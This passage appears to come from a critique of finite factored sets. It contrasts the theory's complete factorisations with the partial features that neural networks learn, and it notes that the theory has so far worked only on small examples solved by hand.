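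The theorems are sound, but the theories may not describe anything people need to describe. Rohin Shah noted a difference between factored sets and machine learning. The features that a neural network learns usually leave out most of its input, so many inputs can share the same features, whereas the factors in a factored set together determine the world completely. Shah answered that a network has limited computing power and can keep only an important subset of the features. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means that the theory describes a complete set of features that no practical learner will have.

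That difference matters for the application David Reber raised in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?*. Recovering even a few useful variables from incomplete features and noisy data would be good evidence for the approach. So far, factored sets have worked only on examples small enough to solve by hand, where a person already knows which variables to look for.
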